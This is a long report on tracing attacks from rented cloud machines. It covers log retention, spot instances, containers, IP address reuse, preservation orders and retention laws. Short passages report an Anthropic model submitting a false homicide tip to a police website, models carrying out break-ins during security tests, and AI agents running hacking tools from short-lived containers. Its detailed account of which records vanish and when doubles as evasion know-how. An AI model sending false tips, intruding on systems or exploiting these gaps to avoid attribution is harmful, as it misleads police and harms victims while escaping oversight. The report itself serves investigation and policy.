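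A provider may also have the information but be unable to release it. Microsoft requires a warrant or court order for a customer's content but only a subpoena for subscriber information, such as a name. Every request must target specific accounts and identifiers. An address and a time would presumably be specific enough, but a request for every customer who rented a certain type of machine that night probably wouldn't, because nearly all of them would be bystanders. This limits how far the police can rely on billing records once the address history is gone.

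The rules are looser when a provider acts on its own initiative. AWS reserves the right to release account information when it believes this is appropriate to protect the security of its customers or others. Google Cloud has a similar clause for preventing harm to the public, as far as the law requires or permits. So in an emergency, a provider could search its own billing records and pass on a name without waiting for a request that identifies the account.

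Figures on past requests could show how often providers find no relevant records. In the first half of 2025, Microsoft received 168 law enforcement requests about accounts associated with enterprise customers. It disclosed information in 73 cases, and in 46 of those it provided only data such as subscriber details and IP logs. In the second half of the year, it disclosed information in 94 of 190 cases, 49 of them with this kind of data.

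These figures cover all of Microsoft's services, and many of the requests probably started from a known email account rather than an IP address and a time. In the first half of 2025, 95 requests led to no disclosure. Microsoft's total combines requests that were rejected or withdrawn, those where it sent the police to the customer instead, and those where no data was available. A separate count of the requests where no data was available, with the age of the records the police had asked for, would test the claim directly.

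## What disappears when a short-lived machine ends?

When a rented machine shuts down, the default audit log keeps its entries, so the link from machine to account usually survives. Evidence of what the machine was doing is lost first, because it was in the machine's memory and on its local disks. The machine's public address then returns to the provider's pool, and another customer may be using it within the hour. How much an investigator loses depends on whether the attack came from a spot instance, a container or a serverless job.

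### Spot instances

Suppose the attack at 02:14 on the 11th came from a spot instance on AWS, and Amazon needed the machine back at 02:40. Amazon sends a warning two minutes ahead, and at 02:40 EC2 signals the operating system to shut down. According to AWS's *How instance termination works*, termination erases the machine's memory and local disks. By default it also deletes the boot disk, which holds the operating system and often the program that was running. Extra disks may survive, depending on how the customer attached them. By default, a disk attached at launch is kept if the customer used the web console and deleted if they used the command line.

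After a machine ends, it remains in the customer's list of instances for what AWS calls "a short time", in practice about an hour. During that time, the labels that the customer gave the machine gradually drop off, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance state changes*. An investigator who gets access to the account after the machine has left the list will have to search the audit log.

According to AWS's *Determine whether Amazon EC2 terminated a Spot Instance*, the audit log also records how the machine ended, with a BidEvictedEvent if Amazon reclaimed it and a TerminateInstances event if a user ended it. The sample BidEvictedEvent lists an account number, an instance ID, a time and EC2 as the caller, but no network address for the machine. Together with the launch entry, the event gives the machine's lifetime, so an investigator can rule out any machine that Amazon reclaimed before 02:14.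 The type of event may also bear on intent, because a customer who ended a machine a minute after an attack has a decision to explain, which may not be true if Amazon reclaimed it.

Azure and Google Cloud give less warning, but by default they stop a reclaimed machine instead of deleting it, according to Microsoft's *Use Azure Spot Virtual Machines* and Google Cloud's *Spot VMs*.

| | AWS | Azure | Google Cloud |
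|---|---|---|---|
| Warning before a reclaim | Two minutes | 30 seconds | Up to 30 seconds to shut down; the customer can choose a 120-second warning |
| What the provider does by default | Deletes the machine | Stops it | Stops it |
| Memory and local disks | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Boot disk, by default | Deleted | Kept | Kept |
| Entry in the customer's list | Disappears after about an hour | Stays | Stays |

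Google Cloud lists a stopped machine as TERMINATED, the word AWS uses for a machine that no longer exists. An investigator used to AWS might therefore not look for the stopped machine's disk, which still exists.

Customers pay to store the disks of stopped machines, so they have a reason to delete them. For groups of spot machines that grow and shrink automatically, Microsoft recommends the setting that makes Azure delete reclaimed machines together with their disks, because it avoids disk costs and quota limits. Large, automatically managed groups are therefore probably the least likely to leave a disk to examine.

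Google doesn't charge for a spot machine that it reclaims within a minute of its creation, so such a machine may be missing from the bill. It will still appear in the logs. Google Cloud's *Create and use Spot VMs* describes a compute.instances.preempted log event that includes the machine's name, its ID and the time of the reclaim.

### Containers

A container usually leaves less behind than a spot instance. Files that a program writes inside a container disappear with it unless the customer stored them elsewhere. On Kubernetes, the program's output goes to log files on the container's host machine. Kubernetes deletes these files when it deletes the pod, the unit in which it starts and stops containers.

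Kubernetes also produces events, short notices that it has placed a pod on a machine, fetched a program's image or stopped a container. By default these expire after an hour. If a container attacked at 02:14 and ended a minute later, the notice of which machine it ran on would be gone by about 03:15. The optional control-plane logs and the log of the kubelet, the Kubernetes agent on each host, may still contain that information. The kubelet log records when containers started and stopped, but if the host was a spot instance on AWS, that log normally disappears with the boot disk.

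Defenders can destroy evidence too, because many security tools kill a suspicious container as soon as they detect it. Srinivasan and Paramadilok (2026), in *CUSTOS*, planted evidence in a running container, then killed the container at the same moment they started to capture its state. They lost the evidence in all 1,000 trials. When their software held back the kill until the capture had finished, the capture succeeded in all 1,000. In a related test, this delayed the kill by only 0.14 seconds and used only about 10 megabytes of storage per incident. The method works only when the defender kills the container, so a malicious program that ends itself gets around it.

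Sysdig (2026), a container security vendor, reported that 140% more organizations than a year earlier automatically end suspicious processes when an alert goes off. Unless these organizations capture the evidence first, more investigations will start after the victim's own software has destroyed the container.

### How long containers live

The most widely quoted figures on container lifetimes also come from Sysdig. Its *2025 Cloud-Native Security and Usage Report* (2025) found that 60% of containers live for a minute or less and 74% for five minutes or less. Only a fraction of the shortest-lived containers ended because of errors. Most were built for brief tasks, such as testing code or answering a single request. Sysdig (2019) reported that the share living less than five minutes was 20% in 2018 and 50% in 2019. The announcement of the 2026 edition doesn't include a newer figure.

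These figures describe Sysdig's own customers. Red Hat's *4 container usage takeaways from the 2019 Sysdig report* (2019) notes that the 2019 results came from a five-day period and might be skewed toward experienced container developers. Dynatrace, another monitoring company, found in *Kubernetes in the wild* that pods that build software ran for a median of 4 minutes, while those that run applications, monitoring and system tasks ran for about 24 hours.

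Sysdig's percentage is also a share of containers, which isn't the same as the chance that an attack came from a short-lived one. If a host starts a one-minute container every minute and runs nine other containers all day, it will have run 1,449 containers by midnight, and 99% of them will have lived for a minute. But at any moment, only one of the ten running containers is short-lived.

An intruder who breaks into an existing application will therefore often land in a container that is still running hours later. Investigators are likely to recover less when the attacker starts the containers, as in the Hugging Face intrusion, which came from many short-lived sandboxes.

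Containers on the same host also tend to share its public address. *A Placement Vulnerability Study in Multi-tenant Public Clouds* (2015) found this on services that run many customers' programs on shared machines. The host gave each program its own port for incoming connections, so only the port distinguished them. The study used the shared address to detect when two programs on Heroku, one such service, were on the same machine. One address at one moment may therefore lead an investigator to several customers.

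### Serverless and batch jobs

With a serverless job, there is no machine in the customer's account to look up. On Lambda, Amazon's main serverless service, the default audit log records who created or changed a piece of code but omits individual runs, which are classed as data events. If the code ran for four seconds on the 11th, the account's records may show only that it existed on that date. The contents of memory are also gone. Srinivasan and Paramadilok note that serverless memory may hold decrypted data, passwords or session keys for only a single run.

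Batch services fall between serverless jobs and ordinary machines. The customer submits a job, and the service finds machines to run it. AWS Batch keeps a finished job in its list for at least seven days, and Google's Batch service deletes it after 60 days. Amazon's container service shows a stopped task for at least an hour.

The job lists kept by AWS and Google are worth checking early because they often include the job's container image and command, which a machine's launch entry may lack. Ten days after the attack, a job may have dropped off AWS's list but would still be on Google's.

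*Secure IP Address Allocation at Cloud Scale* (Pauley, Domico and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither Lambda nor AWS Batch gives its short-lived instances their own public addresses. Their traffic therefore often comes from a shared address.

### Four customers in one day

Pauley and colleagues report from earlier measurements that AWS waits at least 30 minutes before reusing a released address and otherwise picks addresses roughly at random from its pool. Here is how one address might change hands on the day of the attack.

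| Time on the 11th (UTC) | Who held the address |
|---|---|
| 00:05 to 01:31 | Account A |
| 02:05 to 02:40 | Account B, the attacker's spot instance |
| 03:12 to 09:50 | Account C |
| 10:25 to 23:10 | Account D |

The attack at 02:14 UTC traces to account B. But suppose the victim is a London company whose logs use local time, which is an hour ahead of UTC in summer, so its log shows the attack at 03:14. If the company leaves out the time zone and the provider reads the entry as UTC, the provider will trace the attack to account C, which had nothing to do with it. An hour's error in the other direction would lead to account A.

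The 30-minute wait makes smaller errors less dangerous. If the victim's clock is off by less than half an hour, the reported time falls either in account B's period or in a gap when nobody held the address. If it falls in a gap, the investigator can tell that something is wrong with the time. A time-zone mistake can instead move the reported time past the gap into another customer's period, which produces a plausible wrong answer.

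A longer extract from the victim's log can reveal such a mistake when a single line from 03:14 would not. If the attack lasted from 02:06 to 02:38, the London company's log shows it from 03:06 to 03:38. Account C didn't get the address until 03:12, so it can't have sent the first six minutes of traffic.

A busy address could plausibly pass through four customers in a day, though many addresses stay with one machine for months. Pauley and colleagues ran a simulation using records of 24 million jobs from eight Google computing clusters over 31 days, with at most about 119,000 jobs running at once. They assumed that each job had its own public address. With a pool just large enough for the busiest moment, each address would have served six or seven jobs a day on average. They call this a worst case because public clouds often run such jobs without public addresses.

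*Measuring and Mitigating the Risk of IP Reuse on Public Clouds* (2022) describes an experiment in which researchers started more than 3 million servers in one AWS region over 101 days from March 2021. The servers received 1.5 million different IP addresses, 56% of those available in the region. An investigator who looked up one of these addresses with the wrong date could therefore have traced it to a university research project instead of the customer they were looking for.

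The researchers also received more than 5 million messages, many of them sensitive, from cloud services still configured for earlier holders of the addresses. Address reuse can mislead a victim who checks outgoing traffic, too. If malware on the victim's machines keeps contacting the attacker's old address after the attacker has given it up, the later log entries point to whichever customer has the address now.

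According to Pauley and colleagues, AWS tags a released address with the customer who last held it, so that the customer can get it back if nobody else has taken it. The tag can't replace an address history because it identifies only the latest holder. In the example, once account C has released the address, the tag no longer identifies account B.

The same machine can also change addresses. Stopping and starting an ordinary EC2 machine normally gives it a new public address, but rebooting it doesn't. Pauley and McDaniel note in *Cloud Squatting* that customers who bring their own addresses to the cloud keep them. IPv6, the newer addressing system, has so many addresses that providers never need to reuse them. If the attack came from an IPv6 address that the provider never reassigned, getting the time wrong by an hour would not lead to another customer.

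### Shared gateways

When machines share a gateway, even knowing the correct hour may not be enough to identify the right one. The gateway distinguishes the machines behind it by port, and there are only 65,536 port numbers. If the machines open 500 connections a second to the same popular website, a gateway with one public address will go through every port number in a little over two minutes. After that, a port that belonged to one machine may belong to another. The victim's log therefore has to include the port and a time accurate to about a second, and the gateway's records have to be just as precise.

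Heavily shared IP addresses carry much of the internet's traffic. In *Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses*, Hsu, Pearce and colleagues (2026) studied requests to one of the world's largest content delivery networks, which serve copies of websites from machines near their users. They looked for addresses whose traffic rose and fell smoothly over the day, as it does when many people share one address. In their test on a US internet provider, the combined traffic of about 75 subscribers was consistently enough to produce this pattern.

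In July 2025, only 1–3% of active IPv4 addresses were shared this heavily, but they sent 25–54% of IPv4 traffic, depending on the country. Most of this traffic came from home and mobile internet providers. Cloud providers accounted for 14%, largely because of proxy services, which relay other people's traffic. Tracing a proxy service's address leads only to the proxy company's account.

The method misses some of the address sharing that matters most for cloud investigations. Programs that run around the clock don't produce a daily rhythm, so the method may not detect a gateway that serves a thousand containers. The 14% figure is a better estimate of how many people browse through cloud proxies than of how many machines share an address.

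If investigators knew in advance which addresses were shared, they could ask the victim for port numbers before the victim's logs expire. An internet standards document published in May 2026 proposes a way for network operators to report shared addresses. Hsu and colleagues say it is unclear how widely operators will adopt it.

### Large training runs and small jobs

These losses matter least for the largest AI jobs. A training run that keeps tens of thousands of chips busy for months can't begin and end between two log entries. Some of the hardware for such jobs also isn't sold as spot instances. Google doesn't offer spot instances of its A4X machines, which it designed for very large AI models, though it does for some other powerful AI machines.

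A long job on spot instances has to save its progress somewhere that outlasts each machine. Google's sample shutdown script copies a checkpoint, a saved state of the program, to the customer's online storage before the machine goes down, so the next machine can continue from there. An investigator with access to the account may therefore find the checkpoints long after the machines have gone, and the storage charges will be on the bill.

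Restarts make it harder to trace a job from the outside. Google's older preemptible machines always stop after 24 hours, according to Google Cloud's *Create and use preemptible VMs*, while its newer spot machines have no fixed limit. A job that keeps eight of the older machines busy for 30 days needs at least 240 starts, and each start will usually bring a new public address. A victim may have seen just one address for a few hours. If the provider has deleted its address history, that address can't be traced to the account. But if investigators identify the account another way, the audit log will list all 240 starts, and the pattern will be easy to see.

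A small job that runs for a few minutes behind a shared address is the hardest to trace, because it may leave no machine in the account and no address of its own. A large AI model may be directing the job, since an AI agent's hacking tools don't have to run on the same machines as the model. The model may need a server full of expensive chips, but the tools can run in a cheap container in someone else's account, and the victim's log would then contain only the container's address.

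## How late do investigators arrive, and what is left by then?

Dwell time is the number of days between the start of an intrusion and its discovery. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, spent more than 500,000 hours investigating intrusions in 2025. The median dwell time was 14 days, up from 11 the year before, according to its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026).

The median time to detection varied widely by type of intrusion. It was 122 days both for espionage and for cases in which North Korean IT workers had infiltrated a company. Intrusions that used BRICKSTORM, a program that gives intruders lasting access to network devices, went unnoticed for 393 days on average. The median was 9 days when the victim found the intrusion itself and 25 when an outsider reported it, according to CSO Online's *Faster attacks and ‘recovery denial’ ransomware reshape threat landscape* (2026). Outsiders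 reported about a third of Mandiant's cases.

Sophos, another security company, found a median delay of only three days in 661 cases from November 2024 to October 2025. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) attributes the short delays partly to faster attackers and partly to better detection. The sample also helps explain them, because Sophos was already monitoring the customer's systems in 69% of the cases. The median was two days in those cases and five days for organizations that called Sophos in.

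This table compares these delays with how long each provider keeps its default audit logs, which is 90 days for AWS and Azure and 400 days for Google Cloud. The comparison is for someone who requests the logs on the day of discovery and wants the entry for the intruder's first action.

| Cases | Days before discovery | Days left in a 90-day log | Days left in a 400-day log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophos, all | 3 (median) | 87 | 397 |
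| Mandiant, found by the victim | 9 (median) | 81 | 391 |
| Mandiant, all | 14 (median) | 76 | 386 |
| Mandiant, reported by an outsider | 25 (median) | 65 | 375 |
| Mandiant, espionage | 122 (median) | None | 278 |
| Mandiant, BRICKSTORM | 393 (average) | None | 7 |

In a typical case, the default audit log will keep the earliest relevant entries for more than two months after investigators arrive. In more than half of the espionage cases, a 90-day log would have lost those entries before anyone knew there was something to investigate.

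Dwell time runs from the intruder's arrival to the victim's discovery of the intrusion, so it differs from the investigation lag. The victim may need days or weeks more to contact the provider. But an intruder who is still active on the day of discovery has left log entries that are only minutes old, and an investigator could trace those even if the break-in happened a year ago. Someone who rents a machine, attacks once and shuts it down leaves no fresh traffic, so tracing them depends on old records.

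Both companies also count only intrusions that somebody discovered and asked them to handle. Their figures leave out intrusions that nobody has noticed yet, so the real delays are probably longer.

Investigators started late on the BRICKSTORM cases, and Kutscher (2026) writes in *M-Trends 2026* that standard 90-day logs leave organizations unable to tell how these intruders got in or how far they went. The infected network devices hold few other traces because they have little storage and can't run ordinary security software. A company that can't establish what an intruder took may have to assume the worst and tell its customers so.

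Victims' logs can expire much sooner than that. Sophos reported that the number of cases with logs missing because of short retention doubled in a year, largely due to firewalls that keep logs for seven days by default, and in some cases for 24 hours.

### The stolen Microsoft key

In May and June 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read the email of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The group, which investigators linked to China, had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 and used it to forge the tokens that Microsoft's email service accepts as proof that a user has logged in.

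Microsoft never established how Storm-0558 got the key. According to its *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (September 2023), the group most probably used an engineer's account to reach a memory snapshot that contained the key and had been saved automatically when a system crashed in April 2021. Because of its retention policies, Microsoft wrote, "we don't have logs with specific evidence of this exfiltration".

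In March 2024 Microsoft added a correction saying it had not found any snapshot containing the key. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), Microsoft had worked through 46 hypotheses and still didn't know how or when the theft happened. If the group did take the key while it was inside Microsoft's network between April and August 2021, about two years passed before Microsoft saw the forged passes. Logs from 2021 might have confirmed Microsoft's explanation or ruled it out. Without them, the explanation stayed uncorrected for six months, even though Microsoft had no direct evidence for it.

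Short log retention also left the start of the email thefts uncertain. Microsoft dated the first to May 15, but the Board heard that they may have begun earlier, because Microsoft normally kept the logs for 30 days. May 15 is 31 days before the State Department noticed something odd on June 15, so it may be the earliest date the remaining logs covered rather than the day the group arrived.

The State Department noticed the intrusion because it paid for a premium license that included a log of which emails each program had opened. Few if any other victims had such a license. When the Commerce Department learned it was also a victim, Microsoft switched the log on, but it couldn't supply earlier entries because it had never collected them. Microsoft initially told the department that the group took data on June 21, but audit logs it later provided showed that the first access was on June 6.

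The group was working from a virtual server rented from a US hosting company. On June 21, five days after the State Department contacted Microsoft, the government obtained a copy of the server's disk through a legal demand. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, the copy contained valuable information about the intrusion attempts, and analysis of a seized server led the State Department to another compromised account. If the group had used an AWS spot instance with default settings and ended it on June 20, there would have been no disk to copy.

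The Board recommended that cloud providers log all access to customers' business data, give customers those logs for free and keep them for at least six months by default. It recommended keeping logs for systems that hold signing keys for as long as a key is in use and at least two years after it expires, and perhaps ten years for the most valuable types.

Microsoft had already doubled the standard retention period in Purview Audit, which records activity in its office software, from 90 to 180 days in 2023, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Customers with premium licenses got a year and could extend that to ten. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) later announced that Microsoft would turn on the expanded logs for all federal civilian agencies, whatever license they had. Customers get the 180 days automatically, but according to Microsoft, the logs of what users searched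 for in email and shared files stay off until the customer enables them.

These changes help victims of email theft more than anyone tracing a rented machine. The 90-day limit on Azure's Activity Log hasn't changed.

### Logs that never arrived

Longer retention wouldn't have saved the customer logs that Microsoft failed to upload in September 2024. The failure began when Microsoft tried to fix a different fault in its log-collection service, according to SC Media's *Microsoft customer security logs misplaced due to vulnerability*. Microsoft noticed the problem on September 5 and began periodically restarting the affected software or servers, which recovered some of the data, according to Petri's *Microsoft Loses Over Two Weeks of Security Logs for Cloud Services*. It eventually undid the change that caused the problem and told the affected customers, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

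The gaps may have lasted closer to a month than two weeks, because SC Media dates them from early September to early October. The affected products included Sentinel and Defender for Cloud, which customers use to detect attacks, and Azure Monitor, which they use to read the Activity Log. It is unclear whether the Activity Log itself lost entries.

Because only some entries were lost, a customer's log from that month could look normal and still be incomplete. An investigator who found no sign of an intruder would have to check whether the loss affected that product before concluding that there was no intruder.

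### The false tip in Philadelphia

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about a homicide to a Philadelphia police website for unsolved murders. Anthropic had set the model to invent example tasks and carry them out on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The company told the police on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the tip.

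The police had the tip all along, but it was marked as spam, and they apparently had no reason to suspect that an AI model had written it. Anthropic must have kept some record of the run, since it could give the date, the model and the task. If the police had instead tried to trace the tip from the website's logs on October 7, and the model had been running on AWS or Azure, the default audit log entries for the run would have been nine days from deletion.

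Anthropic's transcripts, which record what a model received and did, also allowed it to reconstruct the break-ins that its models carried out during security tests. Anthropic says it began reviewing the transcripts on July 23, 2026, and that the first incidents it found dated back to April. The delay of at least 84 days did not make the transcripts any less useful.

Outsiders can't rely on this kind of record, because only the developer knows what it contains and can decide to search it. A transcript also doesn't record all the traffic that left a machine. In a 2026 follow-up letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked whether anyone had collected network logs of the test environments and complained that Anthropic's reply to an earlier letter had not addressed the question.

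### A 36-hour job, four delays

Suppose a customer rents 64 spot machines on AWS for 36 hours, each with eight graphics processors (GPUs). The job runs in containers under Kubernetes, and all its traffic leaves through one gateway in the customer's account. Near the end of the job, one container breaks into another company's server. The customer then shuts everything down and gives up the gateway's address. The account has default settings, and Amazon didn't take back any of the machines early.

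AWS publishes how long it keeps some of the relevant records. For the others, the table uses assumed, illustrative periods. Each delay starts when the job ends. The table leaves out anything the customer saved elsewhere, such as the container image or checkpoints, which may last much longer.

| Record | Kept for | 6 hours | 10 days | 45 days | 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, local disks and boot disks | Until the machine ends | Gone | Gone | Gone | Gone |
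| Customer's list of machines | About an hour after they end | Gone | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| Kubernetes events | One hour | Gone | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| Flow, DNS and Kubernetes control-plane logs | Off by default | None | None | None | None |
| Audit log | 90 days | Kept | Kept | Kept | Gone |
| AWS's history of who held the address | 90 days (assumed) | Kept | Kept | Kept | Gone |
| AWS's power and network measurements | 30 days (assumed) | Kept | Kept | Gone | Gone |
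| AWS's billing records | Years (assumed) | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |

The customer could instead have turned on flow logs in the default format for every machine's network interface and kept them for 180 days. The next table shows which of the three questions an investigator could answer in each case, assuming AWS and the account holder both cooperate.

| Question | Flow logs | 6 hours | 10 days | 45 days | 100 days |
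|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which account? | Off | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Which account? | On | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Which machine? | Off | One of 64 | One of 64 | One of 64 | No |
| Which machine? | On | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only its private address, if the account is known |
| Which program? | Off | At most the kind of work | At most the kind of work | Only that it rented GPUs | No |
| Which program? | On | Kind of work and the addresses it contacted | Kind of work and the addresses it contacted | GPUs and the addresses it contacted | The addresses it contacted, if the account is known |

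With default settings, an investigator who arrives after six hours is hardly better off than one who arrives after 45 days, because the disks and the Kubernetes events are already gone. The gateway's public address leads to the account, and the audit log lists 64 machines that could have been behind the gateway, but no surviving record in the table links the attack to one of them. The investigator would have to arrive while the job was still running, when someone could copy the disks and turn on flow logs. Mandiant's median delay of 14 days is about nine times as long as the whole job.

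The next big loss comes 88 and a half days after the job ends, when the launch entries expire. The shutdown entries are a day and a half newer, so they last until day 90. In the 36 hours between, an investigator could see who shut the machines down but not who started them. A request on day 45 to preserve the records would still be in time for both sets of entries.

After 100 days, AWS would still have a bill for 512 GPUs over 36 hours, and few other customers would have a similar one. But the victim saw one address and has no reason to suspect that a GPU job was behind it. The bill is useful only if other evidence, such as a tip from an employee or signs that an AI agent carried out the attack, suggests a GPU job.

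Flow logs help most in identifying the machine. An investigator can search them for the victim's address at the time of the attack to find the private address of the machine that connected to it. The audit log then links that private address to an instance ID. By day 100 the audit log has expired, so the investigator has a private address that no longer belongs to any machine. A custom flow log format that includes the instance ID would avoid this, but it wouldn't identify the container if several were running on the machine.

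Even if every machine were as busy as the one in the earlier storage estimate, the flow logs for the whole job would take up only about 16 gigabytes. But a customer who intended the attack could delete them, leaving the investigator with the default results.

The weakest assumption is the 90 days for AWS's address history. If AWS kept it for only 30 days, the investigator could no longer identify the account by day 45, even though its audit log would still list all 64 machines. If AWS kept it for a year, the investigator could identify the account on day 100 and then use the flow logs, which would have 80 days left. On Google Cloud, the 400-day audit log would still be available after all four delays, but the investigator would need an address history to know whose audit log to open.

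## What does the law already make providers keep or freeze?

Police in many countries can order a cloud provider to stop deleting records about a suspect account, usually for two or three months at a time. Far fewer laws require the provider to keep those records before anyone asks. India's rules come closest to requiring a history of who held which IP address. The United States, home to AWS, Microsoft and Google, has no general retention law for cloud companies. Its new export controls on AI computing make data centers check who their customers are, but that check does not record what those customers ran.

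### Orders that freeze records

In the United States, section 2703(f) of title 18 of the US Code lets a government agency order a provider to preserve records by sending a letter. No judge has to approve it, and the agency doesn't have to show grounds for suspicion. The provider must hold the records for 90 days, and a renewed request adds another 90. The duty applies to companies that offer computer storage or processing to the public, so it covers cloud providers. Since the CLOUD Act of 2018, it applies wherever the company stores the records, so a US provider can't refuse because the rented machine was in Frankfurt.

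The agency needs a further legal step to read the frozen records. With a subpoena, it can get a customer's name, address, means of payment and any network address the provider temporarily assigned to them. It needs a court order based on specific facts for most other customer records, and a warrant for the contents of the customer's files. A subpoena is enough to trace a network address to an account, provided the address history still exists.

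The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a 2001 treaty that about 80 countries have joined but China has not, extends this across borders. Each member must let its authorities order fast preservation for up to 90 days at a time, and must also preserve data when another member requests it. Data frozen for another country must stay frozen for at least 60 days, so that country has time to formally request disclosure. Once the request arrives, the data stay frozen until the authorities decide on it. Each member also runs a contact point that is available 24 hours a day, seven days a week.

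Under the EU's e-Evidence Regulation, which has applied since August 18, 2026, a prosecutor or judge in any member state except Denmark can send a preservation order directly to a provider that offers services in the EU, without going through a second government. The order applies wherever the data are. It lasts 60 days, with a possible 30-day extension, and continues for longer if the prosecutor confirms that a production order, which demands the data, has followed. Providers have ten days to answer a production order, or eight hours in an emergency, and member states can fine a provider up to 2% of its worldwide annual turnover for ignoring one. To identify a user, prosecutors can ask for IP addresses and for the source ports and times that distinguish the customers behind a shared gateway.

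### What a freeze can't save

An order to preserve records can't bring back deleted ones, so its value depends on when it arrives. For example, the spot instance carried out its attack at 02:14 on the 11th, and AWS erased its memory and disks at 02:40. An order on the 21st would be too late for those, but in time for the default audit log, including any launch entry less than 90 days old. Whether it would be in time for the address history depends on a retention period that AWS doesn't publish.

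An order can also cover customer-side logs, because they usually sit in storage that the provider runs. Flow logs exist only if the suspect turned them on. If so, the provider can copy them before the suspect learns of the investigation, and the copy survives if the suspect deletes the original. The copy may be unreadable if the suspect encrypted the logs with their own keys.

In the United States, a preservation request covers only records that already exist, and the Justice Department has long advised agents not to use one for future records. If the attacking machine is still running, investigators have to send new requests as new records appear, or get a court's permission to monitor it.

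### One request from Lyon to Virginia

Suppose a company in Lyon is attacked at 02:14 UTC on September 11, 2026, and goes to the police on September 21. Public registers show that the attacking IP address belongs to a US cloud provider, whose machine was in Virginia. The French authorities have two ways to freeze the provider's records.

| Step | Through the Budapest Convention | Through the e-Evidence Regulation |
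|---|---|---|
| September 22 | The French contact point asks its US counterpart for a freeze | A French prosecutor sends an order to the provider's representative in the EU |
| September 23 | The US contact point sends the provider a 2703(f) request, and the provider copies its records | The provider has copied its records |
| End of the freeze | December 22, or March 22, 2027 after a renewal | November 21, or December 21 after an extension, unless a production order follows |
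| Demand for the name | France sends the Justice Department a formal request, and US prosecutors obtain a subpoena | The prosecutor sends the provider a production order |
| Answer | Usually after some months | Within ten days |

The formal request is the slow part of the treaty route because officials in both countries have to review it. In 2013 a US presidential review group estimated that requests took about ten months on average. At that pace, a request sent in early October would be answered in August 2027, more than four months after the renewed freeze ends. The treaty obliges the United States to keep the data frozen until it decides on the request, but section 2703(f) provides for only one renewal. US prosecutors would therefore do well to serve their subpoena before March 22, even if the paperwork for France takes longer.

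The frozen records may show that the machine was only a relay, and that the attacker connected to it from a provider in a third country. In that case, the treaty requires the United States to quickly give France enough traffic data to identify that provider, without waiting for the formal request. France can then ask for a freeze there within days. Otherwise, France could wait ten months for the first provider's records while the second provider deleted its own on schedule.

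The e-Evidence route could produce a name by early October, but a prosecutor normally has to address a production order to whoever controls the data. For the files and logs in a cloud customer's account, that is usually the customer rather than the provider that stores them. The prosecutor may go straight to the provider if nobody can identify the customer, or if asking the customer could harm the investigation. One of these exceptions should apply whenever the customer is the suspect. Orders for the provider's own billing and account records can go straight to the provider, because it controls them.

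A time-zone mistake, like the London company's in the earlier example, can lead the provider to freeze the wrong customer's records. The real attacker's launch entry will drop out of AWS's default audit log on December 10. If nobody notices the mistake by then, the entry is lost, even though the police acted within a day of hearing about the attack. Investigators can avoid this by asking the provider to freeze the address's history for the whole day and the records of every account that held it.

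### Rules that require logs in advance

Some governments require organizations to keep logs before anything has gone wrong. Rules in India and China cover private companies in general. The EU has one rule for cloud providers and another for certain AI systems, and the US government has one for its own agencies.

| Rule | Who must keep records | What, and for how long | Would it identify the account behind a rented machine? |
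|---|---|---|---|
| India, 2022 directions: logs | Companies, data centers, online services and government bodies | Logs of all their computer systems, for 180 days | Probably, if the logs include address assignments |
| India, 2022 directions: customer details | Data centers and sellers of cloud, virtual server and VPN services | Verified name and contact details, dates of hire, IP addresses and purpose, for five years after the customer leaves | Often, but perhaps only to the day |
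| China, Cybersecurity Law | Anyone who runs a network | Relevant network logs, for at least six months | Probably, if the logs include address assignments |
| EU, 2024 security rules for digital providers | Cloud providers, among others | Security logs, for a period the provider sets in advance | Depends on the provider |
| US, 2021 memorandum | Federal civilian agencies | Logs of their own systems, for 12 months in searchable form and 18 more in storage | Only if an agency rented the machine |
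| EU AI Act | Developers and professional users of high-risk AI systems | The system's automatic logs, for at least six months | No |

The directions from CERT-In, the Indian government's computer emergency response team, are the only rules in the table that explicitly require a cloud provider to record which IP addresses a customer used. Their five-year retention period would cover the seven months in Anthropic's case. But they require only the dates of hire, not the hour when each address moved to a new customer, so a provider that kept only dates could comply and still have four candidates for a busy address on the 11th. To choose between them, the investigator would need the provider's system logs, which may be gone after 180 days.

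CERT-In also requires organizations to synchronize their clocks with national time servers or with sources traceable to them, which makes it easier to match a victim's log with a provider's. The rules on customer details also apply to VPN companies, and several removed their servers from India in 2022 rather than comply. Traffic that used to leave through those servers now leaves through other countries, where CERT-In can't demand the records.

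China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since June 2017, requires network operators to keep "relevant" logs but doesn't define which logs are relevant. Network operators include cloud providers and many of their customers. A 2005 regulation from the Ministry of Public Security is more specific. It requires companies that provide internet access through a shared gateway to record which internal address was using which public address, and to keep that record for at least 60 days. The victim's log can't supply this link. Foreign investigators can't request a freeze through the Budapest Convention, so they may reach a Chinese provider after the 60 days have passed.

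The EU's 2024 rules require cloud providers to log network traffic, logins and administrators' actions, and to synchronize their systems' clocks. Providers choose how long to keep the logs but must set the period in advance. Court rulings against blanket retention make it harder for the EU to impose a fixed period.

The White House's budget office issued the US memorandum in August 2021, after hackers had broken into several federal agencies. It covers logs from agencies' cloud accounts as well as from their own machines. An agency that follows it can look back two and a half years to see who launched one of its machines. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that 20 of 23 agencies had missed the August 2023 deadline for the most advanced level of logging. The memorandum doesn't apply to private customers who rent machines from the same cloud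 providers.

In the EU AI Act, a "provider" is a company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market. A cloud company isn't a provider merely because the system runs on its machines. The Act's six-month rule covers high-risk systems, such as those used for hiring or credit decisions, and the logs record how the system worked. For a system that identifies people from their faces, for example, they include when each use began and ended and which database the system searched. Once investigators know who ran a program, such logs may help explain what it did. But an agent built to break into other companies' servers would rarely have logs that comply with the rule.

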